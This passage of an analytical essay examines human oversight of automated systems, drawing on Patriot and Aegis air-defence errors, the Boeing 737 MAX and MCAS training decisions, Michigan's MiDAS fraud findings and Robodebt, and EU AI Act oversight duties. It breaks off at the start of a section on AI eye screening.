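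Automation can also make the extra skill harder to acquire, a problem known as never-skilling. On a manual system, trainees can progress from simple tasks to harder ones, but Patriot's automatic mode gives them little to do at any level. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein's point that software that filters information can keep beginners from seeing the raw patterns that experts learned from. They suggest studying whether operators should learn on a less automated system first.

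Hawley also concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. US policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but in his experience people claimed to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the console. His conclusion implies that a poorly trained crew's catch rate for software mistakes is near zero, so an organization that plans to use such a crew should judge the software as if nobody were watching it.

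The 2003 accidents support this conclusion, but they don't prove that more skilled crews would have prevented them. The Defense Science Board named three main shortfalls. First, the IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Second, air defense units shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews who had learned to trust its software, which suited heavy missile attacks but not the skies over Iraq. Only the third directly concerns the operators. The crew that shot down the Tornado had incomplete communications, no reply from the aircraft and a few seconds to think, and a veteran crew might have fired too. However, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* reports that the British board of inquiry counted crew training among the contributory factors, along with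 the classification criteria and the battery's isolation.

Hawley has doubts about how much training can do. He writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, because people are very poor at staying alert and well informed while a machine does the work. If he is right, longer courses would raise the catch rate by less than his first conclusion suggests, and the Army would also need to change how much it left to the software.

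Patriot's automation could not just be switched off. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defense. Waiting for permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows, so the restriction in effect took Patriot out of action. Luckily, no more missiles came. Before the restriction, Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Hawley still favors a high degree of automation against large missile attacks, where people approving every shot could be overwhelmed.

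### What the Army changed

Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system is not always right. The Army added more oversight of decisions to fire. Trainees practiced situations like those of 2003 and learned how to query the system about why it had identified a target as it did. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), another article by Hawley, explains that the Army also replaced the standby arrangement with a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement.

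Training changed much less. In 2005 and 2006, a unit prepared to test new Patriot software meant to fix many of the problems of 2003. The soldiers completed their scheduled training but did not reach the required level of performance. According to Hawley, friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common during the test. His team then worked with the Army's air defense school on a demonstration course in which crews practiced hard problems repeatedly with expert instructors. The results were good, and units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team thought was the most important part.

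One reason the Army didn't train Patriot crews better was that nobody in the testing process could require it to. When an Army test reveals an equipment fault, the program manager has to produce a plan for fixing it. When a test reveals poor training, the evaluators can only inform the commands responsible, which don't have to reply with a plan. Normal rotation also moved soldiers out of their jobs before they became proficient. Hawley and colleagues pointed to Army aviation as an alternative, because its warrant officers can remain expert pilots for a whole career instead of becoming staff officers. In Horowitz's terms, the Army had the money for Patriot but lacked the organizational capital to staff it well.

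Hawley was assessing reforms he had campaigned for, but J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, reached a similar conclusion. Armed Forces Journal quotes his finding that Patriot had become complex enough to need more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In January 2017 Hawley wrote that the Army still hadn't substantially lengthened training, and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. That assessment is almost ten years old and may no longer describe how the Army trains its crews.

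The Army also tested a larger coordination center at battalion headquarters, modeled on the combat information center on the Navy's Aegis cruisers. Until then, it had left engagements to two people in a van.

### Aegis and Iran Air 655

Aegis is a ship-based air defense system with much the same automated functions as Patriot. It can identify tracks, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire by itself unless someone intervenes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army nevertheless taught its Patriot crews to favor the system's assessments, while the Navy favored the judgment of its people. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a single radar track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode.

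In a 1991 training manual, the Navy also warned sailors that their IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning, and advised them to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that didn't answer. But if time was short and no correct reply came, they were to assume the contact was an enemy. Under that rule, a crew in the position of the Patriot operators in 2003 might also have fired on the Tornado.

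The systems differed in their controls as well as their staffing. Aegis crews can turn on several of the automatic identification functions separately, and can limit automatic IFF queries to a chosen area. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. If Aegis crews caught more of their system's mistakes, finer controls could be part of the reason.

The Navy's approach had already failed on July 3, 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed nearly 300 people. The *Vincennes*, one of the first ships to carry Aegis, was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and its crew had received warnings of a possible attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before.

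According to the analysis that Kahn and colleagues cite, Aegis worked correctly, identifying the aircraft as civilian and showing it climbing. The crew reported a military aircraft that was descending, as an attacker might, and fired. Their authority to overrule the system was meant to prevent errors, but in this case it led to one. A crew that deferred to the system as readily as the Patriot operators did might have spared the airliner.

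Later Navy research blamed the design of the Aegis displays as well as people's tendency to fit new information to what they already expect. A correct reading is of little use if a frightened crew can't find it or misreads it. Reliability here depended on the display and the crew as much as on the radar and software.

The accidents don't show which way of staffing is safer. The Navy had one and the Army had two fifteen years later, in a different kind of fighting, and nobody has published how often either service's crews correctly stopped a mistaken engagement. Much of the evidence for the Navy's skeptical doctrine, including the training manual, also dates from after 1988. The *Vincennes* disaster led the Navy to spend more than ten years studying how crews make decisions under stress. According to Hawley and Mares, the Navy concluded that Aegis operators needed practice with ambiguous situations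 as well as routine drills, and that ships had to train their crews as teams.

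## The Boeing 737 MAX and the price of pilot training

Airlines wanted to avoid retraining their pilots, and Boeing set out to sell them an airliner, the 737 MAX, that required very little retraining. Patriot's developers had similarly expected automation to shorten training. Boeing's goal influenced both the design of the aircraft and what the company told pilots about its flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people. The case is relevant here only for this effort to reduce training, since MCAS followed fixed rules and was not AI, and it did not replace either of the two licensed pilots at the controls.

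Most of the evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. They harshly criticize both Boeing and the FAA, so Boeing's replies should be considered too.

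### What MCAS did

In 2011 Boeing needed a competitor to Airbus's new fuel-efficient A320neo. It believed it had no time to design an aircraft from scratch, so it decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 NG. The 737 sits so low that the new engines would not fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too high, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls.

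The FAA requires test pilots to fly a tightening high-speed turn, in which the control column should resist their pull smoothly. On the MAX, they felt the resistance weaken. Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they didn't work well enough, so it added MCAS. When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

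Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one of them on any flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. CNN, which the House committee cites, found at least 216 reports since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the stick.

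The MAX version could rely on one sensor because Boeing, in its hazard assessment, did not rate an MCAS failure as dangerous enough to require a backup. Boeing based that rating on the expectation that pilots would recognize the failure and stop it within seconds. It in effect assumed a very high catch rate and used it to justify a less reliable design.

### A promise of no simulator

The FAA sets five levels of training for pilots who move to a new version of an aircraft. Level A can be as little as reading a bulletin. Level B can be a lecture or computer course followed by a test, and Level E requires a full flight simulator or a real aircraft. Boeing wanted 737 NG pilots to need no more than 16 hours of Level B training to fly the MAX. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House committee's staff that this was "a design objective". The FAA estimated that pilots could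 finish the course it eventually approved in about two hours.

Simulator sessions cost airlines money, and few simulators were available. In January 2020 American Airlines had one MAX simulator and 4,200 pilots who flew 737s. Training them all in pairs, in three-hour sessions, would have taken 6,300 hours, or almost nine months of running the simulator day and night. Airlines also wanted to be able to schedule the same pilot on an NG and a MAX in one day.

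Southwest Airlines, the first American buyer, had terms on pilot training written into its contract in December 2011, almost five years before the FAA decided what training to require. Boeing agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not, for any reason, fly the MAX and the previous 737 model interchangeably. If the FAA required a simulator or more than 10 hours of training, Boeing would also reimburse direct training costs beyond the first 10 hours.

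The House committee calculates that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million in payments to Southwest. This figure seems to include 115 aircraft that Southwest only had an option to buy, and without them it falls to about $280 million. The contract made payment depend on whether pilots could fly the two models interchangeably, and the committee assumes that a simulator requirement would have stopped them from doing so. Even so, one customer had put a high enough price on extra training to affect how Boeing built the aircraft.

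Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the program's general manager, said they had been largely unaware of the contract, but they almost certainly knew the commercial stakes. In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided, Boeing announced that NG pilots would need no simulator course. In February 2015 Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, warned both men that a requirement above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers because there were too few simulators.

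Both men also argued that the goal was safety rather than money, since a pilot who changes aircraft during the day shouldn't have to keep remembering which one he is in. That is a good reason to make two aircraft handle alike, but it doesn't justify failing to tell pilots about a new system that could make one of them behave very differently.

The goal affected engineering decisions. According to the House committee, it discouraged Boeing from adding a synthetic airspeed indicator, which estimates speed independently of the usual sensors, because the FAA might then have required simulator training. In a May 2015 memo, the FAA complained that Boeing had argued for three years that it couldn't meet the latest certification rules because of their effect on crew training. The memo lists six systems that might need more than Level B training, but MCAS is not among them. The FAA later accepted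 that Boeing had dealt with its concerns, and approved Level B in August 2016.

### Out of the manual

Boeing employees had worried about MCAS and training since at least 2013. That May, one warned in a company database that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because manuals and training would have to change. In June, an employee explained by email that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. Employees therefore planned to call the system MCAS inside Boeing but describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function that also moves the stabilizer. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA approved the plan.

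The description was technically correct, but it became more misleading as MCAS grew more powerful. On the morning of March 30, 2016, program leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. About three hours later, Forkner asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual and training material, describing it as operating far outside normal flight. The FAA official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

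Boeing replied that its employees had repeatedly told regulators and customers about MCAS by name and had called it new. Dennis Muilenburg, then its chief executive, testified that the manual was meant to contain what pilots needed to fly the aircraft rather than details of its systems. The House committee accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS from the FAA, and finds it difficult to know whether Boeing removed the references to deceive anyone or through poor judgment. But the 2013 emails make it hard to believe that Boeing considered only what pilots would find useful.

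Some airlines wanted more training than Boeing was offering. In June 2017 Forkner told one customer there was "absolutely no reason" to require a MAX simulator, and the House committee found that he talked a customer out of requiring one. That December he boasted to a colleague about how much money such conversations saved Boeing. The airlines' wish to save money therefore can't fully explain why training was limited.

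### Four seconds or ten

Boeing assumed that a mistaken MCAS activation would look to pilots like a runaway stabilizer, an emergency in which the motor keeps moving the stabilizer on its own. Pilots learn to stop it by flipping two cutout switches that disconnect the motor. The FAA assumed in its guidance that they would do so within about four seconds, and Boeing assumed the same for MCAS.

Boeing already had a reason to doubt that figure. In late 2012 it tested how its own pilots responded to the failure in a simulator. One pilot, working closely with a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", which in certification means a failure likely to destroy the aircraft and kill people aboard. An engineer then asked whether training and knowledge of the system would make pilots quick enough, or whether Boeing should assume that some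 would still be too slow. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, one of the pilots replied that the question needed more analysis.

Boeing kept the lower rating of "hazardous", one step below catastrophic, for the failure in the high-speed turn. Its internal documents made that rating conditional on pilots being trained to recognize the failure. Aviation Week reports that the four-second figure also helped place the failure in a still milder category, "major". Boeing was therefore counting on trained pilots to make MCAS safe while it worked to keep training short and removed MCAS from the manual. This is the clearest case of the training goal undermining the aircraft's safety argument, whether or not anyone at Boeing noticed the contradiction.

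Two pilots are far too few to estimate a catch rate, and Boeing ran these tests before it made MCAS more powerful, so it had two reasons to test more pilots. But it didn't rerun its safety assessments after the redesign, according to Aviation Week. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no sign that Boeing ever told the FAA about the result, though no rule specifically required it to.

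The FAA's own guidance on how fast pilots recognize and react to a failure was not much better supported. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, found no studies supporting it. Boeing had followed an accepted standard that was largely a guess.

### Three crews

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor was off by 21 degrees. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down while the two pilots struggled against it. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognized what was happening and told them to use the cutout switches. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabilizer or the switches.

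The next day, a new crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard.

In the next two weeks Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines how to handle a runaway stabilizer, at first without mentioning MCAS. Boeing then described MCAS in a message to airlines. On March 10, 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings soon after takeoff, and MCAS activated four times. This crew did use the cutout switches. They then tried to move the stabilizer back with a hand wheel, but the force of the air made the wheel very hard to turn, so they switched the motors back on. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard.

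The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, compared the three flights in September 2019. It found that each crew had responded differently and that none had responded as Boeing assumed. A faulty sensor set off several alarms at once, including a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. Boeing's simulator tests had not included all of these, so the test pilots faced a much clearer problem than the crews did. The NTSB added that an aircraft's design should limit the consequences of human error.

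Only one of the three crews kept control, and it had an extra pilot who could think about the problem while the others flew. The missing manual entry does not fully explain the crashes, because the Ethiopian crew knew about the switches and still lost control.

### How much the training motive explains

MCAS's reliance on a single sensor explains more about the crashes than the training motive does. If MCAS had compared two sensors and ignored them when they disagreed, a fault in one would not have set it off, however little training the pilots had. A Boeing engineer asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. At a meeting in June 2016, Boeing staff discussed false readings and saw no need for a redesign. The emails quoted by the House committee on this question discuss safety and certification rather than training costs. The goal of limiting pilot training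 may have made it harder to question the assumption about pilots that justified the single sensor, but that is an inference.

Weak certification also let the design through. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), also by Democratic staff, cites a government audit that found only 25 FAA engineers and project managers overseeing about 1,500 Boeing engineers acting on the agency's behalf. The FAA received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. This explanation overlaps with the training motive, because the employees who decided to call MCAS an addition to Speed Trim wanted to avoid both extra certification work and training.

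Officials at Boeing and the FAA put some of the blame on the crews. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's safety chief, told members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a one-off caused by poor pilot performance. By the House committee's figures, both Lion Air pilots and the Ethiopian captain had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, though the Ethiopian first officer had only 207. Better flying might have saved either aircraft, as it did on the flight to Jakarta. But Boeing had to design for the pilots its customers employed, and even one of Boeing's own pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond.

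Poor maintenance contributed to the first crash. The Florida company that refurbished the sensor passed it as fit for service, and the installation test in Denpasar did not detect the error. The Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical problems before its last flight, although a whistleblower alleged that the airline kept unreliable repair records. Maintenance can explain the failure of a sensor, but it does not explain why that was enough to bring down an aircraft.

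Boeing also withheld information that had no obvious connection to training. An alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft, and Boeing kept delivering them without telling airlines or the FAA. This suggests Boeing had a broader habit of not disclosing problems.

Simulator training might not have prevented the crashes either. When FAA staff pressed for it in 2015, they had other systems in mind. A course designed around those systems could easily have left out an MCAS failure, especially once MCAS was no longer in the manual. The House committee concludes that the no-simulator goal undermined safety more than any other objective of the program. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the goal largely explains why pilots knew so little about MCAS and probably reduced their chances of catching its errors. The goal does much less to explain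 why MCAS made those errors.

### Boeing's reversal and the 2020 law

In January 2020, Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots before the aircraft returned to service. The *New York Times* reported that pilots in recent simulator tests had not used the right emergency procedures. Boeing also changed MCAS so that it used both sensors and no longer activated repeatedly. According to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, the crashes and grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion. That is about 50 times what the House committee estimated Boeing would have had to pay Southwest if simulator training had been required.

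The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on December 27, 2020. Section 106 forbids the FAA to delegate certification of a safety-critical feature to a manufacturer until the agency has reviewed and verified the assumptions about human behavior behind it. Under this rule, the FAA would have had to check Boeing's four-second assumption about pilots itself, but only if someone had classified MCAS as safety-critical, which Boeing had not. Other sections require the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and to update its rules for new versions of old aircraft. The updated rules must make manufacturers assess the combined effect of their changes, including the effect on pilot training.

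The FAA was slow to carry out the law. It missed a September 2021 deadline for reviewing whether it had enough engineers. Section 106 had taken effect immediately, but in December 2021 the Senate committee's staff were still urging the agency to adopt interim measures to apply it.

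## Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system to accuse people of benefit fraud, find them guilty and start collecting money from them, often without any employee deciding the case. Under the previous system, staff had used their own judgment. The agency later reversed most of the computer's findings.

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) is an extreme example of reducing the need for skilled operators, because its fully automated fraud findings involved no operator. The agency caught none of the errors in those findings unless a claimant objected.

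Michigan had good reasons to want a faster system. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes an agency in serious financial trouble. State unemployment had peaked at 15.3%, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. The state's auditor found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The new system cost $47 million, according to *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (FOX 17, 2016).

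### From a mismatch to garnished wages

Five claimants sued over the system. In a December 2020 ruling in their case, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on "logic trees", which are fixed if-then rules. The agency wrote the rules, and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, turned them into software.

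MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they had chosen electronic notices and 14 if they used paper. If they missed the deadline, the default finding was that they had misled the agency on purpose. Replying didn't always help, because MiDAS had no way to distinguish lies from mistakes. Some of the multiple-choice answers led to a finding of intentional fraud even when the claimant said the mistake was unintentional.

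The system usually made its findings at night. It then sent notices that ended any current benefits and demanded repayment of the overpaid money, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. One of the five claimants, Patti Jo Cahoo, was told to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS arranged to intercept their tax refunds, and if the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency garnished their wages.

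Many people never saw the questionnaire. Some had moved, and others had stopped checking their online accounts once they no longer received benefits. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer receiving benefits. MiDAS also reopened cases, some from as early as 2007, according to a 2017 *Detroit Free Press* investigation republished by Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

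Some of the mismatches were false because employers often reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread the total evenly over the weeks. A person who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other nine, would appear to have earned $400 a week while claiming to be unemployed. Khadija Cole, another of the five, received a notice stating that she had earned $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks.

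In other cases MiDAS lacked documents that the agency had. It could not read papers that staff had scanned into a separate filing system, and some records from the old mainframe were lost or corrupted in the move. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had told the agency that he quit his job, and it had denied him benefits for that reason. MiDAS accused him of fraud anyway. At his appeal in April 2014, the agency's representative conceded that he had not committed fraud.

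### What the 93% figure measures

The widely reported error rate of 93% comes from the agency's first review of fully automated findings, in 2016. The agency checked 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The agency's final review covered findings against 49,910 people and found a lower error rate, reported in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

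| Findings reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Fully automated, final review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by MiDAS, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

If the final count of automated findings includes the first 22,427, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest. In all, it reversed roughly 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. These percentages are shares of the people MiDAS accused, not of everyone whose claim it processed. As with Patriot's engagements in 2003, this is the relevant share for someone deciding whether to act on an accusation.

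A reversal meant that the agency could not support a finding of fraud, but the claimant might still owe money. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. MiDAS was therefore better at finding overpayments than the 93% figure suggests. However, a finding of fraud could turn a debt of $7,000 into one of $35,000. Some of the reversed cases may also have been real fraud, because the agency dropped many findings that were based on averaged wages when employers would not supply weekly figures.

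The reviews cover only findings from the MiDAS period, so they provide no expert baseline. They do suggest that adding a person helped, but much less than one might hope. Findings were reversed 44% of the time when an investigator was involved, compared with 85% when one was not, and that difference may partly reflect the kinds of cases the agency referred to investigators.

Staff did so poorly partly because they had to follow the same rules as the software. According to the district court, employees who made fraud findings used the same logic trees, which required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant failed to reply. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on the cases with staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributes 72% of the reversals to averaged wages. Averaging was agency policy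 until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, so an examiner who applied the policy correctly would have made the same mistakes as the software.

### Why the agency kept using it

Most of the harm fell on people outside the agency. Carr describes claimants who lost homes to foreclosure, had cars repossessed or went bankrupt, and some who were still failing credit checks years later. None of these losses appeared in the agency's accounts. Because the agency paid for so little of the damage, its break-even harm under the adoption rule was very high.

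The agency could gain from a mistake, since penalties went into an account it administered. *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (Gielczyk, 2019), a brief for Michigan's House of Representatives, shows that the account's revenue rose from $26.7 million in the fiscal year before MiDAS to $61.0 million in 2015–16. Its balance rose from $3.1 million in 2011 to $160.1 million in 2018. But revenue had already doubled in the three years before MiDAS, and the account also receives penalties and interest from employers. Gielczyk writes that nobody knows how much came from people wrongly accused.

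There is little evidence that the agency kept MiDAS running to collect penalties, though the penalties may have made the agency less curious about its errors. In the system's first two fiscal years, the state spent only about $1.1 million a year from the penalty account. Lawmakers later came to rely on the account, and in 2017–18 they used $14.5 million from it to replace general state funds in job programs, but the automated findings had stopped by then.

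Staff cuts are another common explanation. The agency had about 1,200 workers in 2012, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012). It laid off 432 of them that year, leaving about 800, as Wyant (2012) reported in *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees*. The agency expected to save about $35 million a year. Those laid off included an examiner with more than two years' experience.

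The layoffs came a year before MiDAS started, though, and officials attributed them to falling caseloads and federal funding rather than automation. Of the 432 workers, 177 were temporary staff hired for the recession. The agency had signed its contract with FAST in 2011, so managers may have found it easier to cut staff because they knew the system was coming, but the reports don't show this. The cuts left the agency hard to reach. In August 2012 it answered fewer than a tenth of the more than one million calls it received.

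The agency had also come to see its examiners' caution as a problem. Its consultant, CSG Government Solutions, advised it to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought the penalties too harsh. Some of that reluctance probably protected innocent people. CSG recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed. But the request for bids, which CSG helped draft, called for software that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention", according to a later ruling in the Cahoo case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

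That ruling also shows that warnings did not reach anyone who would act on them. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the policy unit, testified that his advice against the rules for finding fraud "went unheeded". The collections staff heard from angry claimants but did not review fraud findings, and they told callers who wanted to dispute one to hang up and call customer service. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, said of MiDAS that, apart from an occasional hiccup, "it did what we thought it was to do." She was largely right, because the software was following its rules, but testing only whether it met its specification would not have shown the agency that the specification was wrong.

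Appeals were the main outside check, but judges and other officials resolved only 4,955 fraud cases that way, about 7% of all the findings from the period. MiDAS also treated a failure to answer its questionnaire as an admission of fraud, so it did not distinguish people who had never received the questionnaire from guilty people with no defense. The agency would also get fewer complaints as more notices failed to reach people.

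Even so, administrative law judges, who hear appeals against state agencies, were blaming MiDAS in written decisions by April 2014. Moffett-Massey said she ended the automatic findings around August 2015 because her staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. The agency therefore still had employees who could recognize the problem. More examiners might have warned managers sooner, but that would have helped only if managers had listened.

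### Exposure and lawsuits

The US Department of Labor reviewed the agency's practices in 2015 and told Moffett-Massey in September that an automated system may not make a fraud determination. She replied that her staff had searched the rules and found no such limit. In February 2016 Michigan's auditor general published a critical report. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed for a review and made the review's 93% figure public in December 2016. In January 2017 the state moved Moffett-Massey to another job.

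The agency settled a first federal lawsuit in February 2017, agreeing to suspend collection on automated findings and review them. By August it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based only on a mismatch identified by a computer.

Refunds did not compensate people for a lost house or a bankruptcy. Grant Bauserman, the lead plaintiff in a state court case, had protested in time when the agency demanded $19,910 from him. It took his tax refund anyway, and declared its findings void three months later. The state argued that he could not sue it for damages. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that he could, because existing law gave him no adequate remedy.

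That October the state agreed to pay $20 million. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), a judge gave final approval on January 29, 2024. This was more than eight years after the automatic findings ended. About 3,000 people shared the money, an average of less than $7,000 each. The agency has said that computer errors led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people, but the settlement covered only those who had to pay or lost a tax refund without a chance to be heard, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

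The *Cahoo* plaintiffs did worse. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ruled for Geskey and Moffett-Massey, holding that the procedures in the four remaining plaintiffs' cases had not violated any clearly established law. The agency's errors cost the state about $41 million in refunds and the settlement combined, which is less than it had paid for MiDAS and a weak deterrent for an agency considering a similar system.

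### Robodebt

Australia removed a similar human check in its Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015. The government compared people's yearly income in tax records with the income they had reported every two weeks while on benefits. Staff had previously investigated mismatches and could ask an employer for pay records before deciding that someone owed money. Under Robodebt, the government asked the recipient to explain the mismatch. If the recipient didn't reply, the system could average the yearly income and raise a debt without an officer examining the case. As in Michigan, the government saved money by leaving the checking to people who often no longer had their payslips.

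### Requiring a competent overseer

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, includes duties aimed at this kind of failure. It classifies AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits as "high-risk". Article 14 requires the companies that supply such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them in it.

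These duties do not apply yet. The EU had set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used for benefits. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm VdA gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products.

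The delay was partly meant to allow technical standards and guidelines to be ready first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the EU only gained time. She complains that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment made mostly cosmetic changes.

The Act might not have covered MiDAS. According to the Act's preamble, its definition of AI should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, which fairly describes MiDAS's logic trees. An agency that replaced MiDAS with a machine-learning model would have to appoint a competent overseer, but one that kept the old rules might not, even if those rules were wrong more often. An agency that kept them would still face some limits, because European data-protection law separately restricts decisions made entirely by machine.

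Michigan's experience also suggests that a duty to involve people can fail if nobody enforces it. State law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine the facts, and the district court thought it obvious that MiDAS was not a representative. The agency still ran the system for almost two years.

The Act does not define "necessary" competence. Neither article sets a minimum amount of training, specifies whether an overseer must be able to do the task without the system, or limits how many cases one person may oversee. An organization could appoint a qualified examiner but give her only thirty seconds per file, which would make her little better than the "warm body" that Hawley saw at Patriot consoles.

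It is just as hard to determine whether an overseer has the necessary authority. Under CSG's proposal for MiDAS, an examiner could have disagreed with the computer, but a manager would then have had to approve the decision. Agreeing required no approval, so an examiner with a backlog would have had a good reason to agree. A court would have to decide whether an examiner in that position had enough authority. Putting known errors into an overseer's caseload and counting how many she corrects would be one way to test this, but neither article requires anyone to measure it.

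## Eye-disease screening by staff with a few hours' training

Software that checks people with diabetes for eye disease is probably the best case for a tool that needs little skill. A clinic worker with a few hours' training photographs the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether the patient should see a specialist. No specialist reads the photographs, and as with Michigan's fraud findings, nobody on the spot can correct a wrong decision. But the first company to make such software had to measure how often it was wrong before selling it, and many of the patients would otherwise have had no eye examination.

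Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina. Treatment works best early, but many patients don't notice the disease until they have lost some sight. According to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, more than 24,000 Americans lose some vision to it each year, and fewer than half of patients keep to the recommended schedule of examinations. The world has about 233,000 ophthalmologists, most of them in rich countries, while about 80% of people with diabetes live in poor and middle-income ones, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*.

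### A trial with novice operators

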